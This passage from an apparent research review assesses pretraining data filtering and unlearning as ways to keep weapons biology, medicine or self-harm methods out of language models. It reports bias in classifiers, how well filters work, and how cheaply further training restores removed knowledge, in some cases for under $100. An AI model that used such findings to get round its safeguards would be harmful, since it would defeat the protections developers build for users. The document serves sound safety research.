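Classifiers can also wrongly flag text about some groups of people more often than text about others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl, identified the people named in them, and looked up their gender and origin in public databases. They then applied seven filters based on ones developers have used and counted how many mentions of each group the filters removed.

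Five of the filters look for harmful language. Each removed the largest share of mentions from a group of women, although the difference was negligible for Google's Perspective API. A list of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A classifier trained to detect abusive comments removed 0.9% and 0.3%. This is partly because these filters react to sexual language, and the occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor.

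The harm filters also often flagged different sentences. A profanity classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that the abusive-comment classifier flagged. The other two filters select for quality by keeping documents that resemble a trusted source such as Wikipedia, which does not remove harmful text that is well written. The Wikipedia version discarded about 15% of sentences but kept around 90% of those that the harm filters had flagged, which fits what Mendu's team found in FineWeb.

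In a follow-up with more systems, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would have removed. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a pretraining filter had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the figure for typical flagged text could be lower. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the sexual word list flagged 77% of those that mention transgender people and 49% of those that mention cisgender people. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta that developers use to screen conversations, flagged 38% and 22% respectively.

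None of these filters was designed for self-harm, and both studies counted mentions of people rather than measuring any loss of medical knowledge. A self-harm filter would probably have a similar effect on text about people who have been through a crisis. First-person accounts of recovery and prevention pages for groups at higher risk often mention self-harm in the everyday words that a filter would look for. Clinical guidelines use more technical language, so a crude filter might remove less of them. If so, a developer who tested the model only on exam questions would see no damage, even if the filter had removed much of what the model could have learned about how people in distress talk and what has helped them.

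### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check any of this for a commercial model. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and found that developers had become less open about filtering over time. The reports for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and several others did not mention filtering harmful text from pretraining data. Google's report on Gemma mentioned heuristics and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content", and its report on Gemini mentioned filtering based on the company's policies. Neither description is detailed enough for a reader to tell whether a page on overdose care stayed in the corpus.

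These reports are mostly from 2024 or earlier. O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that have since mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. The most detailed account from a large developer, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), describes an experiment at Anthropic with text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple rules that block particular web addresses or explicit profanity and remove little harmful text. Such rules would miss a calmly written page about a self-harm method.

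NVIDIA's recent model card for Nemotron 3 has an entry for methods used to address illegal or harmful content in the training data. The company's answer describes tests of the finished model, including a review of every prompt and response in the suicide and self-harm category. These tests check what the model tells people rather than what it learned, and the card does not mention removing self-harm text from the training data.

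None of these developers reports removing self-harm text from pretraining data. Some may do so without announcing it, since a broad "harmful content" filter could easily cover self-harm. If so, they have not published the definition they used, the threshold, the filter's precision and recall, how much text they removed or how much of it was medical.

Developers do publish precision and recall for less sensitive filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how a new language model was built, gives a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0% for a detector of scanned pages garbled by repeated text. Such pages are rare, so a random sample would have contained too few to measure recall. Beam's developers collected more of the likely cases and weighted the results to represent the whole corpus. The same procedure would suit a self-harm filter, for which the best public estimate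 of recall is based on twelve pages. The developer would need clinicians to label the sample, but could publish the error rates without releasing any of the text.

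## Experiments that remove whole documents before training

Several teams have removed the documents they judged to be about one subject, trained a model on the rest, and compared it with a model of the same size trained on everything. This comparison shows how the removal affects the model, which a classifier's error rates can't. None of these experiments removed documents about self-harm. In the most thorough one on a language model, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove biology related to biological weapons.

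### A keyword list and a second opinion

O'Brien and colleagues began with 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, had collected as examples of the unwanted knowledge. They used Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, to search 15,231 of these papers for technical terms that are rare in ordinary writing, and then to check whether each term was relevant to biological risk. They also dropped terms that were common in both the papers and a general biology collection. This left 6,178 terms, each with at least 40% of its occurrences in the weapons-related papers.

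The filter keeps any document that contains fewer than two of these terms, as 91.58% of the pretraining corpus did. The rest can go to a second stage, where a small classifier, ModernBERT, estimates the probability that a document contains the unwanted knowledge. The team trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. At this stage, the filter keeps a document only if the estimated probability is below about 1%.

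Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with far more science and question-answering. The strong filter removes every document with two listed terms, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The weak filter treats the pretraining text the same way, but the classifier reviews the final stage, which reduces removals there to 4.96%. To keep the amount of science about the same, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had cleared.

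### How much harmless text the filter removed

On a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, the keyword list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Those figures imply that it flagged about 53% of the harmless documents, many of them general biology papers. Precision fell to 44% when the team added 7,664 web pages. The list had already flagged all of these pages, so they included none of the harmful pages it misses, and its recall on ordinary web pages is unknown.

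The team did not measure precision on the training corpus, but its other data allow a rough estimate. To train the classifier, the team had Llama label about 75,000 web pages that the keyword list had flagged. Llama found the unwanted knowledge in about 8,500 of them, or 11%, even though the team had told it to count borderline cases. If those pages were typical of the 34.5 million documents that the strong filter removed from pretraining, about 30 million of the removed documents did not contain that knowledge.

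Many of the terms on the list were medical, such as "immunosuppressive therapies" and "inactivated vaccine". The documents that the classifier also marked for removal still included a review of possible infectious causes of Crohn's disease, a study of blood samples from people with hepatitis B, and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics. The team says the papers removed from its largest scientific source were commonly about biomedicine, public health and virology. The filter was meant to remove material about weapons, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary medicine.

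### What the models knew afterwards

The first two rows of this table show accuracy on weapons-related biology, where a lower score is better and guessing gives 25%. The other rows show general ability.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
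| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

Filtering reduced the models' scores to about chance when they could not compare the options, but it removed only about half of the above-chance score when they could. The team suspects that the models were exploiting patterns in the options, which would make the second row the better measure of knowledge.

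The unfiltered model had limited knowledge of the subject. The team stopped training it when its score on the full version of WMDP-Bio reached about 50%, to save computing power for the filtered models. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 65% on the version in the first row. The filter therefore kept a weak model from gaining this knowledge, and a stronger one might have learned more from the documents the filter missed.

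Filtering reduced general ability only slightly. The weak filter did not measurably lower scores on these four tests, and the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues concluded in a plain-language account of the work that removing too little is a more common concern than removing too much.

### The medical subjects nobody scored separately

That conclusion is reasonable for general ability, but the experiment offers little support for it in medicine. For their main comparison, O'Brien and colleagues split MMLU into 53 subjects far from the target and a second group containing only high-school and college biology. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap heavily with WMDP-Bio. The experiment therefore did not measure the medical knowledge closest to what the filter removed, which is where damage is most likely.

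The 53 subjects include clinical ones, such as professional medicine, but the published results don't give separate scores for them. An average over so many subjects can hide a large loss in a few of them. If all subjects counted equally, the strong filter's 1.7-point drop could come from five medical subjects that each lost nearly 20 points while the rest stayed the same. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average can't rule it out. The team has released the models, so anyone could run the medical questions separately.

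O'Brien and colleagues also released a model trained with a much lighter filter. This filter used both stages throughout, set the classifier's threshold at 50%, and removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. It is closer to what a developer would want for self-harm, but the team left the model out of the main tests.

### Training the knowledge back in

To see whether the filtered models could regain the knowledge, the team trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the weapons-related papers. Their scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of unwanted text. The effect of circuit breaking disappeared after a small amount of the same training. Circuit breaking also failed after training on Wikipedia articles unrelated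 to biology, while that training left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

The team also tried training on false information. It used a language model to rewrite the weapons-related papers so that they were full of errors, then mixed them into the final stage of training. This did little to slow relearning, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the target knowledge, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the vocabulary. In medicine, this method would be unacceptable even if it worked, because a model trained on false toxicology could repeat it to a nurse.

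### When the information is in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use information supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of one weapons-related paper. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this improvement, but combining the supplied abstracts with further training defeated every defence the team tried.

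The team suggests that a company could take advantage of this by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. This approach would suit a hospital tool that looks up poisoning guidelines, as long as the model could interpret them.

The experiment gives only partial reassurance about that. The researchers asked Claude for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand, so a high score shows that the model can find an answer in a passage. Applying a poisoning guideline to a patient also requires background knowledge to account for their age, other illnesses and symptoms, and filtering may have damaged that knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap between the filtered and unfiltered models may remain because the best answers draw on both the prompt and what the model already knows.

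### How much a commercial developer removed

The Anthropic experiment by Chen and colleagues targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. A drop of 2.9 points sounds trivial, but guessing gives 25%, so they measured only the part of the score above chance:

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance) = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

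Filtering therefore removed one third of the above-chance score. Each accuracy has a published margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the true loss could be from about 22% to 44%. By the same calculation, O'Brien's weak filter removed 50% of the above-chance score when the answer options were shown and 84% when each answer was scored separately. The comparison is rough because the tests and models differ, but Anthropic's filter seems to have left more of the knowledge.

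It also did less visible damage. At that threshold, scores on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and school and college science did not fall significantly. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, scores fell mainly in chemistry and biology, the harmless subjects closest to the target. They did not report medicine separately. For a self-harm filter, the closest subjects would be pharmacology, toxicology and emergency medicine, and removing more than a third of the targeted knowledge would probably remove some knowledge of those subjects first.

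Their results also show that classifiers that score well in tests can still filter training data poorly. They tested the classifiers on synthetic documents that Claude wrote in answer to harmful and harmless exam questions. The best classifier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harm, had an F1 of 0.96, against 0.94 for a much smaller fine-tuned model. But when they used both together, filtering no longer reduced the model's harmful knowledge and slightly increased it. They suggest that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

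### Damage to neighbouring subjects

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) separately tested a subject closely related to the target, which O'Brien's experiment did not do. Their target was medicine itself. They used a classifier to rank a corpus of educational web pages by medical content, then deleted from the top until 20% of the tokens were gone. They then measured the loss on the correct answers to exam questions. In their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, filtering raised this loss by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects.

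When Rathi and Radford removed documents with medical content, the damage to biology was between 24% and 35% of the damage to medicine at all four model sizes they trained, while a general average barely changed. Part of the reason is that deleting a document also deletes its non-medical content, which token filtering tries to avoid. For example, a whole biology page may be deleted because one paragraph covers human physiology, which Rathi and Radford count as medicine. Self-harm methods overlap with toxicology at least as much as medicine does with biology, so removing documents about those methods could do proportionally more damage to toxicology.

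Some subjects are much easier to separate. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. The filtered models, which ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, were clearly worse at predicting viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. On other proteins, the loss changed by no more than 0.008 at any size.

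Narrow filtering also worked surprisingly well. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the training data, raised a 650-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins by 0.161. Removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, raised it by 0.102, nearly two thirds as much.

This result may not carry over to self-harm, because the two problems differ. The team could identify what to delete from a public database that records which organism each protein comes from, but no database records which sentences in a pharmacology textbook would help someone hurt themselves. The models also seem to learn little about other proteins from viral ones, whereas medical knowledge and knowledge of self-harm methods share many of the same facts.

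### The cost of reversing a filter

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. The 3-billion-parameter model caught up with the unfiltered one after 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip, which would cost between $47 and $79 to rent. Other teams also found that the removed ability came back cheaply, except in O'Brien's experiment:

| Experiment | Removed subject | Largest model | Further training | Result |
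|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Weapons-related biology | 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens | Still below the unfiltered model |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | 100,000 tokens | Matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | $47–79 of computing | Matched the unfiltered model |

The results in the first two rows differ partly because the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which depends on their style as well as their content. A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a short novel, could teach a model how such papers are written without restoring many of the facts. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, which depend more on the facts.

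Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing O'Brien's filter would also cost less than $100. They base this on O'Brien's own training runs, which each used about $50 of computing time. Those runs did not bring the filtered models up to the unfiltered level, so the figure is better read as the cost of an attempt. It also leaves out the cost of suitable training text. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, which might deter someone interested in weapons. That expense would matter less for self-harm, because so much information about methods is already on the open web.

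A longer attack might have succeeded. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) point out that O'Brien's further training amounted to only 0.055% of the original pretraining. They removed all but 3% of the documents about Rust, a programming language, from the training text of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model then predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they put the documents back, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the text the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

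It isn't clear whether withheld knowledge would be harder to restore in larger models. Marosi and Antal found that a model needs less data to regain a withheld skill as its general ability improves. Maiwald and colleagues found that their larger models learned faster from each step of further training, but filtering had also left them further behind, so they needed more training in total. All of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones.

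Glarou and Jaggi tried to make the removed knowledge harder to relearn. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. Their largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only 0.01% of its pretraining. The method also makes a classifier's mistakes more harmful. If the classifier wrongly flagged a guideline on overdose care, the guideline would be missing from the ordinary training text, and the extra steps could also train the model to predict it badly.

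A hospital or company that retrains a filtered model for medical use might also unintentionally restore some of what the filter removed. O'Brien's filtered models were unaffected by training on general Wikipedia articles, but a medical company would use medical text. Something similar happened when Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of the original gap.

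### Skills the remaining text can teach

A model could also learn part of a removed subject from the remaining text, without anyone retraining it. Marosi and Antal tested this with models that learn chess from game records. They trained some on games in which neither king was ever in check, then showed them positions with a check. These models ranked the move that was played as the best of the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models that had seen checks in training. The models trained without checks had learned most of what makes a good reply from the rest of the game.

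The result was very different for a notation rule. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text, using matching digits to mark where a ring of atoms begins and ends. A model that received no training signal for the closing digit gave it a probability of 0.0004 where it belonged. The digit is a convention, and the model did not learn it from the rest of the text.

Medicine contains facts of both kinds. A model could infer the general way a drug does harm from the remaining pharmacology, much like the reply to a check, while a treatment threshold set by a committee is more like the notation rule. Neither experiment involved medicine, so this is only an analogy.

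### No experiment on self-harm methods

No one appears to have published an experiment that removed text about self-harm methods, trained a model on the rest and tested what it knew. Mendu and colleagues built a classifier with a category for self-inflicted harm but did not use it to run such an experiment. The developers of Beam filtered sexual content and personal data, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves detection tailored to "individual harms" to future work.

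The most closely related work is *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which describes filtering for harmful text in general. Its pipeline scores each document in two ways and uses the more severe score, to miss as little unsafe text as possible. A model then rewrites harmful documents with an explanation of the harm, so that historical and scientific facts are not lost. Rewriting could help with text that encourages self-harm, because the new version can drop the encouragement. But it is a poor way to remove knowledge of methods, because a rewrite meant to preserve facts may preserve the dangerous ones too.

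O'Brien's procedure would be hard to copy for self-harm because it depends on technical terms that are much more common in weapons-related papers than elsewhere. Text about self-harm uses everyday words and the names of ordinary products and medicines. These appear far more often in harmless writing, so few would meet the requirement that at least 40% of a term's occurrences come from harmful documents. A looser rule would flag much of pharmacology and most writing on suicide prevention. The keyword stage could still save computing power by selecting pages for review, but the classifier would have to make nearly all the decisions.

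O'Brien's team replaced the documents it removed with related ones that the classifier had cleared, a step that would carry over well to self-harm. A developer could use clinician-checked guidance on overdose care and prevention as the replacement, so that if the filter wrongly removed some pages on these topics, the model would train on others more often.

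## An experiment that removes medicine token by token

Rathi and Radford filtered whole documents and also individual tokens, so that the harmless text on a page could stay. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology, the closest subject. Their experiment measures how cleanly a filter can separate two related subjects, and what would happen to a model if a self-harm filter removed too much medical text.

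The experiment used a definition of medicine based on clinical use. The definition covers symptoms, diagnoses and treatments, the drug industry, medical devices, human physiology, infectious disease, neurology and medical genetics. It leaves out psychiatry, psychology, public health, health policy, pregnancy and childcare. Much writing on suicide prevention falls under these subjects, so a perfect filter would have kept it, but the experiment did not test whether the models still knew them.

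Rathi and Radford trained four series of models, with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. One series used the full text, one left out medical documents, and two used different forms of token filtering.

### Labelling single tokens

Labelling millions of words by hand would take far too long, and the right label depends on context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. Rathi and Radford took their labels from the internal activity of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits that activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. One version of Claude described the features and another judged which descriptions were medical. After Rathi and Radford dropped features with unreliable descriptions, 600 were left.

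A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features far more strongly than usual (four standard deviations above the mean). The label then spread to adjacent tokens that activated at least one of the features, and this step was repeated until no more tokens qualified. Spreading the label lets the filter catch whole phrases. For example, it should flag all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter".

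Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they labelled 128,000 documents this way and used 8.2 million tokens from them to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. Its F1 on web pages was 0.89, against 0.81 for a classifier built on ModernBERT, the kind of model O'Brien and colleagues had used. Both scores measure agreement with the automatic labels, not with a doctor's judgement.

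The classifier found medical tokens in about 77% of documents, and in 37% of documents they made up more than a tenth of the text. A separate document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those were medical. Removing the flagged documents would therefore delete as much other text as medical text, and would leave the medical passages in the remaining documents.

### Masking and removal in one sentence

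In ordinary pretraining, the loss on a document adds up how badly the model predicted each token. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens out of the sum:

L(θ) = − Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, p is the probability that a model with weights θ gives it after reading the tokens before it, and mᵢ is 0 if the token is flagged and 1 otherwise. Training changes the weights to reduce L, so it never rewards the model for predicting a flagged token. But the model still reads flagged tokens when it predicts later ones. Token removal uses the same sum but also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it either.

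Take the sentence "The goalkeeper sprained her ankle, so the match was postponed", treat each word as one token and ignore the punctuation. Suppose the classifier flags "sprained her ankle":

| Token | m | What the model reads with masking | What the model reads with removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | The | The |
| goalkeeper | 1 | goalkeeper | goalkeeper |
| sprained | 0 | sprained | placeholder |
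| her | 0 | her | placeholder |
| ankle | 0 | ankle | placeholder |
| so | 1 | so | so |
| the | 1 | the | the |
| match | 1 | match | match |
| was | 1 | was | was |
| postponed | 1 | postponed | postponed |

Ordinary training sums ten loss terms, while both kinds of filtering sum seven. If the model gave "sprained" a probability of 2%, ordinary training would add −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss and adjust the weights to make that word more likely next time, whereas filtering would set this term to zero.

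Masking leaves the words about the ankle in the model's context when it predicts "postponed", so the model may learn that a sprain can stop someone playing. If those words are removed instead, it can learn only that something about the goalkeeper led to a postponement.

Some researchers use masking because it lets models learn this kind of knowledge. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, trained a model on toxic Reddit posts while masking the toxic sentences. The model became better at recognising toxic text without producing more of it. They also trained models on documents about invented entities, aiming to teach the facts but not the names. The models could answer questions about the entities while avoiding their names.

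A model may therefore still learn something about a dangerous fact that its developer has masked. In a poisoning guideline, the sentence after such a fact often depends on it, and learning to predict that sentence could teach the model part of the fact. For knowledge of self-harm methods, removal is safer than masking, although the model then learns from less coherent pages.

### A 7,000-fold slowdown

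Rathi and Radford first compared token and document filtering in models with 521 million parameters, varying the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical articles, token filtering harmed the model's predictions of biology articles less than document filtering did.

They then measured how the effect changes with model size, using a quantity they call compute slowdown:

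compute slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. These numbers are easier to understand as model sizes. Larger models in the experiment also trained on proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The equivalent unfiltered models would therefore be:

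document filtering: 1.8 billion / √30 ≈ 330 million parameters

token removal: 1.8 billion / √7,000 ≈ 22 million parameters

The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million parameters, which corresponds to a slowdown of about 890 times. The 7,000 figure therefore seems to come from extending the curve well beyond the smallest model. It is good evidence of a very large effect but not a precise measurement.

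The test also favoured token filtering. Rathi and Radford used the labelling method that had trained the filter to remove non-medical tokens from the medical articles, so they scored the models on the kind of token the filter had withheld. A model that has rarely seen a medical term will predict it badly even where the term conveys no medical fact. Some of the slowdown may therefore come from unfamiliar vocabulary.

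The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filtering. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports a similar trend in an experiment that tried to keep virology. Larger filtered models learned the excluded subject less well, while their performance on virology held steady. Marosi and Antal suggest that a model learns part of a withheld skill from the rest of its training text. As the model improves, that part becomes small compared with what direct examples would have taught it, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens.

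The gap might not keep widening, because Rathi and Radford's largest model was tiny by today's standards and a far more capable model could learn from the few examples that a filter misses.

### Exam questions and open answers

Loss on medical text is an indirect measure of medical knowledge, so the largest models were also tested on multiple-choice exams. Models trained on filtered text scored close to chance on questions from the US medical licensing exam and from Indian medical entrance exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

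A chance score means less here than it would for a leading model. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller unfiltered models did too poorly on these exams to reveal any effect of filtering. Even their largest model was small, and filtering kept it from learning what a small model can learn about medicine, which is much less than a doctor knows.

The damage to biology may also have been larger than the exam scores suggest. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the token removal with their own classifier and measured the model's loss on the correct answers, which can rise even when its choice of answer stays the same. Across four model sizes, the loss on biology rose by 25% to 33% as much as the loss on medicine. The proportion was about the same with document filtering, although token removal took away about twice as much medicine. This suggests that removing single tokens is not enough to protect a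 neighbouring subject. It does not contradict the finding that token filtering is more precise, because the biology test had only 454 questions and Glarou and Jaggi did not compare the two methods at equal damage to medicine.

Rathi and Radford also asked the 1.8-billion-parameter models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. They report that token filtering made answers ten times less likely to be correct and four times less likely to be relevant and coherent. The caption of the matching figure instead gives "up to 20×" for correctness and three times for relevance and coherence. The caption may describe the worse of the two token methods, but they don't confirm this. On requests unrelated to medicine, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

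The wrong answers were often fluent. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one filtered model defined a cold as a lack of heat. Another described a blood clot in an artery as an infection of the heart and liver. Some answers became repetitive, which a reader would notice, but others read like ordinary health advice.

The experiment's strongest warning for anyone designing a self-harm filter is that removing knowledge from a model does not train it to tell users what it lacks. If a careless filter removed toxicology, a parent who asked about something a child had swallowed might get calm, well-written but false reassurance. A developer would therefore need to test the model's answers to such questions and train it to direct people to a poison service when it lacks the information to answer.

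### Errors in the labels

To see how much the classifier's mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random. The classifier already disagreed with the automatic labels on 11% of tokens. If they flipped a share r of its decisions, the total error became:

error = 1 − 0.89 × (1 − r) − 0.11 × r

Flipping 5% of the labels, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Even small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors made less difference once the labels were poor.

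Marosi and Antal's chess experiments help to explain why a few missed tokens matter so much. They used loss masking on replies to check and kept a share f of those moves in the training loss. Their formula for the result is:

odds with a share f kept = f × (odds with all kept) + (1 − f) × (odds with none kept)

The odds here are the odds that the model chooses a legal reply over one that leaves its king exposed. In the better-trained models, masking every reply cut these odds about 70-fold. The formula predicts that a filter that missed a tenth of the replies would cut them only about ninefold. A filter with 90% recall can therefore leave a model much more capable than the recall figure suggests.

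One remedy is to lower the threshold so that the filter catches nearly all the target text, though it also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this can make even a poor classifier effective if the model is large enough, because a large model can relearn the harmless subjects from the text that remains. But the more aggressive filters also lowered performance generally. Lowering the threshold is also riskier when filtering out self-harm than when filtering out medicine as a whole, because the few pages that contain a specialist treatment fact may all resemble the text the filter is meant to remove.

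Some of the results are more encouraging. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on labels for single tokens. Clinicians could therefore label whole sentences about self-harm, which is far more practical than marking each word. A stronger token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels could also outperform it, but this did not work for document classifiers.

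Developers can't make up for an unfiltered start by filtering only the later stages of training. When Rathi and Radford trained models on unfiltered text for the first 40% of pretraining, filtering became about ten times less effective.

### Training medicine back in

Rathi and Radford then trained their filtered models on medical papers until the models predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. For comparison, they did the same to models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of the unwanted subject. The unlearned models started with a far higher loss on medical text than the filtered ones, but most of the difference disappeared within a few training steps.

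Glarou and Jaggi ran a similar comparison. This table shows how much text each intervention took to reverse, relative to document filtering:

| Intervention | Original experiment, 1.8 billion parameters | Later experiment, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Document filtering | 1 | 1 |
| Loss masking | 2 | not tested |
| Token removal | 8.7 | 2.2 |

Token removal was the hardest of these to reverse in both experiments, but its advantage over unlearning fell from 13-fold in the original to about 1.5-fold in Glarou and Jaggi's. Glarou and Jaggi used a different training algorithm and tuned the unlearning method separately for each model size, which may have strengthened it. The 13-fold advantage may therefore depend partly on the original experiment's settings.

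None of these barriers was high in absolute terms. In the later experiment, a model recovered from token removal after training on about 230,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels. Marosi and Antal estimate that recovery in the original experiment took less than 0.2% as much text as pretraining.

### Refusal and the boundaries within medicine

Filtering might make a model harder to control if it has to understand a subject to recognise requests about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more general requests. The model trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The one trained on filtered documents refused general requests almost as often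 as health questions.

They suggest that the models learned to distinguish words they had been trained on from words they had not. Medical terms are unusual enough for this to work. It would probably work less well for self-harm, because a question about a method can consist entirely of everyday words the model has seen many times. They make the same point about toxic text, whose words also appear in harmless contexts.

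Another test, more relevant to a self-harm safeguard, checked whether the internal activity of 61-million-parameter models could distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. Models trained with token filtering did much worse than the unfiltered model, although they could still tell medicine from other subjects. A model that treats all of medicine as a single unfamiliar subject could learn to refuse every medical question, but it could not easily refuse a dangerous question while answering a similar one about treatment.

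A narrow filter should do less damage of this kind, because the model would still learn most of medicine, but the missing part would also be harder to recognise from unfamiliar words. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, therefore keep the hazardous sentences and put a special marker before each one during training. They then teach the model to give the hazardous answers only after that marker and to refuse the same questions without it. In 24 training runs, models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (a rank correlation of 0.54). Because the knowledge stays in the weights, the method suits a company that keeps its model on its own servers but not one that publishes the weights.

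### Deleting sentences from a clinical page

Token filtering could keep much of a clinical page that document filtering would delete. For example, a poisoning guideline might have 2,000 tokens, of which 60 contain method knowledge. A document filter that flags the guideline deletes all of it. A perfect token filter removes only those 60 tokens, or 3%, and keeps the sections on symptoms, monitoring and aftercare. The model loses nothing of medical value if the removed tokens describe a procedure that no clinician needs.

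If the removed tokens state a treatment threshold that clinicians need, even a perfect filter removes the threshold and keeps only the text around it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for information that is both useful and dangerous.

The surrounding text may also reveal the deleted fact. For instance, the model might reconstruct a missing threshold from a worked example further down the page. The experiment's filter dealt with this by removing medical language wherever it appeared. A self-harm filter would have to find every passage that implies the fact while leaving the rest of medicine in place.

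Tokens that convey self-harm methods would also be much harder to find than medical ones. Medical language is common and has a recognisable vocabulary. In Glarou and Jaggi's version of the filter, the threshold with the best F1 flagged 9.2% of all tokens. Suppose one token in 100,000 conveys method knowledge and a classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. In a billion tokens, it would find at most 10,000 real targets and raise about a million false alarms, for a precision of about 1%. The false alarms would make up only 0.1% of the text and would remove short phrases instead of whole pages. But they would probably fall most often on warnings, safe limits and overdose advice, where losing a few words can remove the point of a sentence.

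Such a gap could also make the model's answers misleading. If the filter removed the thresholds from many guidelines but left the surrounding sentences, the model could learn the usual wording without learning the numbers. When a doctor asked for a threshold, the model might make up a plausible one, as the filtered models did with their explanations of a cold. Multiple-choice exams could miss this unless they included questions on the deleted facts.

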